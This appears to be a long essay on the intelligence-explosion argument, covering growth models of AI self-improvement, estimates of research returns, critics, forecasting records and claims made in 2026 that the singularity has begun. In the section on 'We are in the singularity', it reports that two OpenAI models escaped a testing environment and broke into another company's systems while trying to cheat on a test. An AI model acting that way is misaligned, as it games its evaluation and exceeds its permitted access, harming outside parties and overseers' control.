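Chalmers sorted the possible obstacles into three groups. Structural obstacles would stop the improvement itself. Human intelligence might already be near the maximum, people might be too limited to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns might diminish. He found the first two unlikely, since it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently reached the upper limit. He took diminishing returns more seriously, and replied by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in ability between them is fairly small, but Turing designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. This is suggestive, but it is a single example, and Turing drew on the work of many other people.

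Correlation obstacles would leave an explosion too narrow to matter much. Programming ability might rise sharply without any comparable gain in waging war, making peace or solving social problems. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) develop a version of this idea. They separate the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. Only the narrow abilities drive the feedback loop. AI systems could therefore keep getting better at making AI software more efficient, and at similar tasks with quick, checkable answers, while progress elsewhere stayed slow.

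Chalmers considered the manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, the most serious. He thought disasters and shortages of energy or money were less likely to stop the process than a decision not to continue it. People might ban the work, or the machines might see no advantage in building their own replacements. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the government would not impose one, because a foreign power would then get there first. Public opposition has since had some effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance.

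### A model of the feedback loop

The size of the steps matters most for the third premise, and economists already had a formula for how research turns into progress. It comes from a 1995 model by the American economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of a technology, L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant. For AI, A usually stands for how efficiently the software uses computing power. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the percentage growth that a fixed number of researchers can achieve.

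As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, L depends on A. Software that needs half the computing power lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. Replacing L with A gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the same type of equation that von Foerster fitted to world population. If the exponent is above 1, which happens when λ/β is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and the solution reaches infinity at a finite date.

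The ratio λ/β, the returns to research, is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of research effort before growing difficulty cancels the benefit. If the ratio is 1.2, doubling the workforce yields 1.2 doublings of A, which then increase the workforce by 1.2 doublings, more than the one doubling that started the loop. With a ratio of 0.8, each increase is smaller than the one before it.

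Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of A takes six months. With λ at 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last, and the formula diverges after about 3.9 years. With λ at 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long. The table shows how long A would take to reach various levels.

| Growth in A | Returns of 1.2 | Returns of 1.0 | Returns of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times (5 doublings) | 1.9 years | 2.5 years | 3.4 years |
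| About 1,000 times (10 doublings) | 2.9 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| About 1 million times (20 doublings) | 3.6 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| About 1 billion times (30 doublings) | 3.8 years | 15 years | 212 years |

The three cases would be hard to tell apart for about the first two years, especially with imperfect measurements, but later they differ enormously. Even with returns of 0.8, progress in this model slows but never stops, and there is still a 32-fold improvement in under three and a half years.

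The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress speeds up, but how quickly depends on the difference between them. If λ were 0.6 and β were 0.5, the returns would again be 1.2, but the formula would diverge after about 7.5 years instead of 3.9.

### Estimates of the returns

Researchers estimate the ratio by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did this in a March 2025 paper for the research group Forethought, using earlier studies of several kinds of software. They concluded that returns above 1 were plausible once AI had fully automated AI research.

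In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) ran a model many times, varying the returns from 0.4 to 3.6, the initial boost from automation, and the distance to the limits of software. They put the chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one at about 60 percent, and the chance of more than ten years in one at about 20 percent. These figures depend heavily on the ranges they used, which they chose largely by judgement.

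In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made a more direct estimate for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured progress by how much less computing power or data the software needed each year to get the same result, and effort by the number of research papers or authors in each field. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90 percent range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, which is entirely above 1, but the ranges for the other two fields extend down to 0.73 and 0.38.

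Ho and Whitfill then tried a different measure of effort, using OpenAI's growth in staff and computing power after 2022. On a logarithmic scale, software efficiency was growing by about 1.1 a year and their weighted average of staff and computing power by about 1.15. Dividing the first by the second gives returns of about 0.96, just below 1. The answer therefore depends on what counts as research effort. Counting papers in one field leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, and counting one company's resources leaves out what it learns from universities.

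*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the three estimates based on papers to calculate how fast progress might speed up. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both trying to automate their own research. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at the original pace takes about five weeks. The formula makes A infinite about two months later, which is a good reason not to take the end of the curve literally.

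A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of their research, whereas Jones assumed that extra researchers would get in each other's way. One explanation Chan and colleagues discuss is that computing power grew very quickly in the same years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from this growth instead. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of computing power and much smaller ones with little. If computing power stopped growing, the returns would therefore be lower than the historical figures. Other errors make the estimates too low, since most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run.

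These calculations all assume that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop was already strong enough to speed itself up in 2026, with people still doing part of the work. They measured AI ability with Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. In their data, software has to become about 2.7 times as efficient to add 6.5 points to the index. For the loop to speed itself up, those 6.5 points must also make research at least 2.7 times as productive, which is roughly 15 percent per point.

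Cunningham and colleagues found a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Its Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about what 9 percent compounds to over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, so the true gain per point was probably below 9 percent, but they also think it is rising. In a note for METR (2026), a group that tests the abilities of AI systems, two of them wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

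### Does computing power stop the loop?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other trial work. A million artificial researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

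Ho and Whitfill guessed that computing takes up about two thirds of research spending at a leading company. In a standard economic model, extra researchers without extra chips would then be a third as effective, so the returns would have to be above 3, instead of above 1, for progress to speed up. Dividing their central estimates of the returns by three gives 0.4 to 0.63, which is below the original threshold of 1. With the λ and β of the worked example, a ratio of 1.2 would likewise fall to 0.4, and progress would slow with every doubling.

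Even this model may overstate possible progress, because it lets unlimited researchers produce unlimited progress with a fixed number of chips. Economists often use a more flexible formula in which a number called ρ (rho) measures how well one input can replace another. If ρ is negative, neither input can fully make up for a shortage of the other. When thinking and experiments count equally, an infinite supply of researchers could make progress at most 2^(−1/ρ) times as fast. That limit is 2 if ρ is −1 and 32 if ρ is −0.2. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates a limit of about 30 for the second case.

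At 30 times the normal pace, a year of progress would take about 12 days. A ceiling at that speed would rule out infinite growth but still allow a short burst of very fast progress. The value of ρ for AI research, which measures how easily labour can replace computing, is therefore crucial, and nobody knows it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from spending at four leading AI companies. When they counted all research computing together, labour seemed able to replace it fairly easily. But when they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, labour could hardly replace computing at all, and a software explosion looked impossible.

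People who expect an explosion reply that better software gets more out of the same chips. If a program needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many researchers and experiments. This works if small experiments are informative. But if an experiment is useful only at a fixed fraction of the size of the largest models, and those models grow as software improves, each useful experiment will need as much computing power as before. Researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones, though some methods that work well at small scale fail at large scale. Ho and Whitfill suggest settling the question by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and seeing how much each team discovers.

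Work that AI cannot do may also hold back an intelligence explosion. Suppose a program splits its computing power equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process comes to need no computing power, the program becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases to cause spurts of growth that fade until AI learns to improve the other process. Chan and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite modelling in which automation overcomes such obstacles if it spreads fast enough through both software and hardware research, but they admit that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult.

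### Harder ideas and weak evidence

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that defenders of the intelligence explosion have not given enough evidence for so strong a claim. He takes the hypothesis to be that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate through recursive self-improvement, until it causes a break in human history. He argues that such sustained acceleration is rare, so predicting it requires strong evidence, and that Good and Chalmers offered mostly general reasoning.

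His main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. The standard evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. They compared research effort with results in computer chips, farming, medicine and other fields, and found that the same rate of progress took more and more researchers. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

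That figure doesn't rule out an explosion, because the growth model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, in β. The outcome depends on how much harder they get compared with how much extra research effort each improvement supplies. In 43 years of Moore's law, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. The returns were therefore about 5, meaning that each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of transistors. If every doubling of chip performance had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have sped up a great deal, even as ideas got harder to find. This didn't happen because faster chips didn't do the research.

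The figures from Bloom and his colleagues are less encouraging for the American economy as a whole, where they imply returns of only about a third. Because the figures include spending on equipment as well as people, the returns to labour alone would be lower than 5 for chips too. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up even while each step takes more work, if more work gets done in a year and researchers can build on what others have finished. Printing and computer networks have helped in this way before.

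Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the resources people put into it. In chess, for example, computing power has grown exponentially while ratings have risen in roughly a straight line. But whether progress looks slow depends on the scale. As Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning. A steady rise in rating therefore means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent are growing exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, but we can't infer from either how much better a stronger mind would be at designing computers.

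Thorstad's complaint about evidence is weaker now than when Good and Chalmers wrote, because researchers have since measured some of the returns. But most of the estimates have ranges that include values above and below 1, and the data come from years in which people did the research.

### Minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a different argument against a self-improving mind in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always the ability to do particular things in a particular body and environment. A human brain placed in the body of an octopus would not become a superintelligent octopus, and would probably die within days. People with very high IQs rarely achieve far more than others, because their circumstances limit them. He also thought that no single brain designs anything as intelligent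 as itself, and that civilisation does so over many generations, through its books, tools and institutions.

That same year, Yudkowsky replied that humans and chimpanzees live on the same planet, under the same laws of nature, but only humans have been to the moon. A better brain evidently does make a difference in many environments at once. Chollet could answer that early humans had much the same brains as we do and didn't go to the moon.

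His point about civilisation has become easier to answer since then, because an AI company could run a whole population of researchers instead of one. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run about 20 million, though they consider anything from 2 million to 200 million possible. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, a day, and they divided this by the roughly 500,000 that AI agents use on a research task that would take a person a working day. The estimate assumes that future systems as capable as human experts would cost no more to run than current ones. It also assumes that research can simply be divided among more workers.

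Chollet's argument is hardest to answer in fields where progress depends on slow physical processes. A new drug, for example, has to be tested in a living body, and greater intelligence can't remove that wait. But improving AI mostly means writing and testing software, and an AI system can change a program, run it and see at once whether the change helped. His argument is therefore a weaker objection to an explosion in AI research than to the expectation that every other science would explode with it.

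### What would be exploding?

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who works on mathematical theories of intelligence, replied to Chalmers in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He distinguished thinking faster from thinking better. If a society lives inside a computer and engineers double the computer's speed, everything inside speeds up together, so the inhabitants notice nothing unless they look out and see the rest of the world moving at half its former pace. People outside see more happening in the same time, but the inhabitants are no cleverer. Hutter also pointed out that some measures of intelligence have a maximum. He and Shane Legg had proposed one that scores an agent by how well it does across all computable environments, and no agent can exceed the score of a perfect one.

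The difference between speed and intelligence may not matter much to people outside, since a thousand years of ordinary research in one calendar year would transform their lives even if nobody inside had become any cleverer. Still, Hutter's distinction exposes a weakness in the growth model, where A usually stands for efficiency. Ord observes that such a model describes an explosion of labour, in which the same sort of mind becomes cheaper and more numerous. Ho and Whitfill say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, would probably achieve little. Minds that also improved in quality might speed up progress more than the model predicts, but nobody has a good way to convert a gain in intelligence into an equivalent number of extra researchers.

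Ord also shows that a measure can go to infinity without anything very strange happening. If a system's accuracy on one kind of question rises from 90 percent to 99 percent and then to 99.9 percent, its average error rate falls from one mistake in 10 answers to one in 100 and then to one in 1,000. If it reaches 100 percent, the average number of answers between mistakes becomes infinite, but the system just gets every question of that kind right and might still be hopeless at everything else.

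### The shortest possible step

The growth model treats improvement as continuous, but in practice somebody has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and he proves that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks to zero quickly enough. Otherwise, only a finite number of finite improvements can happen before any given date, so the level reached is finite however large they are.

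In the worked example with returns of 1.2, the twentieth doubling takes 13 days and the thirtieth about three. A major training run in 2026 could take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If each generation doubled A once and took at least three months, that minimum would start to slow growth after a little under two years. From then on, A would grow 16-fold every year. It would take 5.7 years to reach a million times its starting level, instead of 3.6, and it would never reach infinity.

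Ord finds it quite plausible that progress would speed up while machines took over from people, settle at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and later level off. Developers may be able to shorten the steps by improving a model after training instead of starting again. But he doubts that every important part of the process can become arbitrarily fast, since designing new chipmaking machines can take decades.

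A company also can't avoid the delay by adding more researchers, because some discoveries have to come before others. Ho and Whitfill object that the standard model would allow an infinite number of researchers to make infinite progress in five minutes. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current state of the software limits how much progress can be gained at any moment by adding researchers. This version gives more plausible results, but its parameters are even harder to estimate.

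### Physical limits

Physics rules out infinite intelligence, as Chalmers accepted. Any computer has a finite amount of energy and works at a finite speed. But a limit defeats the argument only if it lies close to human ability, and very few people think it does. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit through a birth canal, and sends signals along its nerves far more slowly than a wire can.

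But a particular kind of machine could stop improving well short of the physical limits. Ord lists several lower limits. The best possible silicon chip may be much worse than the best possible computer, and the best neural network may be much worse than the best program for the same chip. The data people have collected may also lack information a machine needs for some skills. Two explosions that started with different designs could therefore end at different levels, and neither would necessarily produce the all-knowing mind assumed in some discussions.

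Davidson and Houlden guessed that software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times as efficient before reaching its effective limits. At the low end of that range, growth in the example with returns of 1.2 would stop after 20 doublings, about three months before the date when the formula gives infinity.

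## How have the forecasts fared, and has the singularity begun?

The argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't imply a date, and most people who have dated the singularity have done so by extending past trends. The best-known dates are Ray Kurzweil's. He expects AI to be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and the singularity to follow in 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that we will then "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with our machines.

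### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treated biological evolution and technology as a single process in which each stage supplies the tools for the next. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so progress grows exponentially. He also argued that as a technology becomes cheaper and more useful, people invest more in it, which raises the rate of exponential growth itself. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limit, but he expected a new method to replace it each time.

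His main evidence was a graph of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which showed how much computing speed $1,000 bought. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines ranged from the mechanical devices used in the 1890 American census to integrated circuits, so the trend had continued through four changes of hardware.

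Kurzweil also estimated that the overall pace of technical progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace. He seems to have counted each decade at the pace reached by its end: ten years at double the 2001 pace, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, for a total of 20,460 years. If the pace rises continuously instead, the total is about 14,800. The larger problem is that nobody knows how to measure a year of progress. Kurzweil used the time between "paradigm shifts", but deciding what counts as one is a matter of judgment.

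The two dates come from his 2005 book and depend mostly on computing power. He put the capacity of a human brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much by around 2020. He expected scientists to spend most of the following decade working out how the brain works, and engineers to turn their findings into software by 2029.

For 2045, he multiplied 10¹⁶ calculations per second per brain by roughly 10 billion people to get 10²⁶ for the whole human race. He calculated that $1,000 would buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would add a billion times the present capacity of all human brains every year.

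Kurzweil's curve continues smoothly through 2045. He accepted that growth stays finite and only appears to break to people with unimproved brains. The date depends on his choice of a billion as the threshold, and a million would have moved it to about 2037. His forecast also requires the computing power that $1,000 buys to double about every nine months between 2020 and 2045. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI studied graphics chips, the kind used for AI, and found in 2022 that computing power per dollar had been doubling about every two and a half years. At that pace, the same improvement would take 83 years. AI companies have obtained their enormous computing power largely by spending far more money.

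### Two critics of the curve

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves answered Kurzweil in "The Singularity Isn't Near", published in *Technology Review*. They pointed out that his law only describes the past and could stop holding. They also thought faster hardware would not be enough, because writing the software would require a detailed scientific understanding of human thought. They argued that such research doesn't speed up on schedule, because the further scientists get into a natural system, the more special cases and new theories they need. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. They expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

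Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because the human genome, once compressed, holds only about 50 million bytes of information. Both sides were wrong about how AI would be built. Developers created the AI systems of the 2020s by training very large networks on human writing, without first understanding the brain. This removed Allen and Greaves's main reason for expecting a long delay. The complexity brake may still apply to sciences such as medicine, where researchers must understand a natural system.

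Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts for business, objected to the shape of the curve. Natural growth usually follows an S-curve, also called a logistic curve:

dx/dt = r · x · (1 − x/M)

Here M is the ceiling and r is the growth rate at the start. When x is 1 percent of M, the growth rate is still 99 percent of r, and when x is 10 percent of M, it is 90 percent of r. The early part of an S-curve therefore looks exponential, and someone who has only seen that part can't tell where the ceiling is.

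In 2002 Modis collected 13 lists of milestones in the history of the universe, life and humanity, and fitted both kinds of curve to them. He judged the S-curve fitted better, which meant change was already at its fastest and would slow from then on. Kurzweil used some of the same data in his book to support the opposite conclusion, and Modis complained about this in a 2006 article, "The Singularity Myth".

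Kurzweil usually answered that each technology follows its own S-curve and that a series of them can add up to exponential growth. That is true as long as someone keeps finding the next technology. Modis's forecast of a slowdown has done badly for AI, but his point about early data still holds. The lists of milestones are weak evidence for either man, because people remember more from recent centuries than from distant ones, which alone makes history seem to accelerate.

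### The record of dated forecasts

Researchers predicted dates for human-level machines well before Kurzweil did. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, begins with Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, who wrote in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. This took 39 years. In 1970 another founder, Marvin Minsky, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The site lists only failed and undecided forecasts, so it can't be used to measure how often forecasters are right.

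The table covers the people who matter most to the idea of the singularity. The forecast for 2009 comes from Kurzweil, in *Accelerating Intelligence*.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, before the end of the century | Missed |
| Moravec | 1988 | Computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010 | Missed |
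| Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years; a surprise if before 2005 or after 2030 | Thirty years ended in 2023; the outer date is still open |
| Moravec | 1999 | Robots with human-level intelligence by about 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil | Undated | By 2009, computers "disappear", and glasses and contact lenses write displays onto the retina | Missed |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Open |
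| Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity in 2045 | Open |

Moravec's first forecast shows most clearly what went wrong, because the hardware arrived early but the software did not. In 1988 he estimated that matching a brain would take about 10 trillion calculations per second, and that a supercomputer would be that fast by 2010. The Earth Simulator, a Japanese machine used to model the climate, was more than three times as fast in 2002, but nobody knew how to make it think.

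Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. GPT-4 was the most capable AI system the public had used until then, but it was not a superhuman intelligence. Vinge therefore missed his central date, though he may have been only a few years early. Kurzweil's date of 2029 was far earlier than most researchers expected in 2005, but it is now close to what the heads of AI companies expect. If 2029 proves right, some of his reasoning will still have been wrong, since computing power has not become as cheap as he expected and developers did not copy the brain.

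### Eighteen months of underestimates

Forecasts made since 2025, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared what several groups had predicted with what happened over 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months happened in six to 18 months.

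His own forecasts were among the more optimistic, and reality overtook several of them:

- In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 97 percent in 2030. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.
- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23 percent by the end of 2026. AI had reached 53 percent a year before that.
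- Most forecasters expected AI to handle tasks that take a person three hours, with 80 percent reliability, by the end of 2026. It could do so in April. Todd had said six hours, which still looked about right in October.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to have yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. They had $100 billion by July.

Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

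He traces some of his errors to a misreading of percentages. On a logarithmic scale, where progress is steady, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large as a rise from 10 to 20, because both are doublings. Someone who sees the first rise and expects another two points next will guess far too low.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives nearly the opposite impression. It covers the most publicized predictions, and by September only one of the five it could settle had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include Elon Musk's forecast that an AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by then.

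The two results are compatible. Five predictions are a small sample, and an editor who picks the most attention-grabbing ones will find many that go too far. Todd mostly scored people's numerical answers to set questions, many of them about test scores. Neither he nor most other forecasters expected large effects on total output or employment by now, and there have been none. People have therefore underestimated what AI systems can do, while some of the most prominent speakers have overestimated how soon AI would change everything else.

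Todd also checked *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research within about two years. Events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario described, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. This counts against Vinge's claim that nobody can see ahead, because writers who extended the recent trend came fairly close.

### "We are in the singularity"

Elon Musk has been announcing the singularity since January 2026, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. In the summer he argued that AI "is already superhuman at many things". Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has been more careful and places humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". Amodei prefers the phrase "the AI exponential".

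Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known statement on a podcast in July. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said, adding that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment at lunch, not very seriously. Days earlier, OpenAI had revealed that two of its models had escaped a closed testing environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026).

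Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed with people who took the break-in itself as a sign of the singularity, in an interview for *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The models were trying to cheat on a test that people had given them and had not set their own goals, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. The incident is good evidence that capable systems can be hard to contain, but it has little bearing on whether they can improve themselves.

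In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and central bankers at the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting in Bangkok that "the singularity is here". He defined the singularity as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and he quoted Vinge in support. He published the lecture in issue 477 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark 2026).

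Over eighteen months, Altman first described the singularity as under way and later as still ahead. In June 2025 he opened his essay "The Gentle Singularity" with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expected new abilities to seem astonishing at first and then become routine, so that nobody would notice a break. He also thought that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights, which was correct. In July 2026 he said humanity was inside the singularity. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in December he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity".

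He seems to have changed what he meant by the word. In 2025 he used it for a gradual speeding up, which belongs to Yudkowsky's Accelerating Change school, although "event horizon" is Vinge's image. In December he meant full recursive self-improvement, which he treated as a step that nobody had chosen to take yet. He was not very confident that people would be safe if somebody took it, and he wanted governments to limit how fast and how far it could go. He also shared Vinge's worry that people would lose the ability to understand and predict much smarter models.

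Clark called his lecture "Inside the Event Horizon", but it also belongs mainly to the Accelerating Change school. He predicted faster science and great wealth in the coming years, which he couldn't have known if Vinge's strong claim were true. Hassabis's foothills metaphor implies that most of the progress is still ahead. Musk's remark sets the lowest standard. A computer has been superhuman at chess since 1997, and whether being superhuman at "many things" amounts to a singularity depends on which things they are. Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which is the closest to Good's meaning. The same article reports that the industry has not reached full recursive self-improvement.

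### Mathematics and code

The best evidence that something new began in 2026 comes from mathematics. AI systems proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations that describe moving fluids. They also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, and settled several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. By October they had solved hundreds of other open problems. Clark notes that in many cases the AI supplied the central idea.

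These results are evidence against the view that AI can only rearrange what it has read. In mathematics, they also partly satisfy Vinge's condition that greater-than-human intelligence drives progress. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof quickly and no experiment is necessary. Drug research is slower because it still requires trials in patients. Sanders mentions rentosertib, a lung medicine that the company Insilico Medicine created with AI. The first patient in its latest trial received a dose in September, and the company expects to enrol 320 patients over 52 weeks.

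Mathematical discoveries also do not improve AI unless they lead to better algorithms or training methods. Evidence of a feedback loop has to come from inside the AI companies. Clark said that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. In July, Anthropic gave a similar figure of eight times as much code merged into its shared software per contributor per day.

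Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold increase in code implies that each researcher is a little more than twice as productive, according to a summary in METR's *Notes*. People write the most valuable code first, so each extra line tends to be worth less. The quality of AI code also varies. METR found in March that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in one widely used benchmark.

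### OpenAI's loss curve

In November OpenAI published a pretraining loss, a measurement that AI companies normally keep secret. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that most of what AI systems do draws on this ability to predict, so the loss is a good way to follow progress.

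Perplexity expresses the same quantity in terms of a number of choices. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone guessing among ten equally likely options. Researchers usually plot the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss.

The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February, or 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the annual fall in perplexity rose from about 2 percent to about 14 percent. The 7.1 ratio depends on how the lines are fitted, and METR gives a range of four to ten.

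A pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), offered an explanation without self-improvement in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had trouble training larger models for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips kept growing. When it solved the problem around March 2026, two years of ordinary progress arrived at once. The numbers fit this account fairly well. The loss fell by less than 0.1 in the first three to four years and by about 0.12 in the nine months after February. Over the whole period, the fall averages a little under 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate instead of seven times. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly in 2027, but if AI help is behind the change, it should keep falling at least as fast.

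There are also doubts about the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. Early and late models divide text into pieces differently, and it is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for that. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is unlikely.

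Even a perfect measurement of loss would cover only part of AI progress. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, and from letting models reason at length before they answer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. He published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's.

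The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell sharply but two indexes that combine many tests of ability showed no matching jump. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that METR researchers offered a possible explanation on 5 December, which is that models also differ in how well they use extra text while working through a problem. Progress in that skill can raise test scores even when the loss barely moves. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The loss curve is therefore good evidence that pretraining improved quickly in 2026, at least at OpenAI, but it can't show why.

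### Is AI speeding up its own development?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) approached this question more directly by examining how much AI was accelerating research at the company. Readers can judge only part of the result, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

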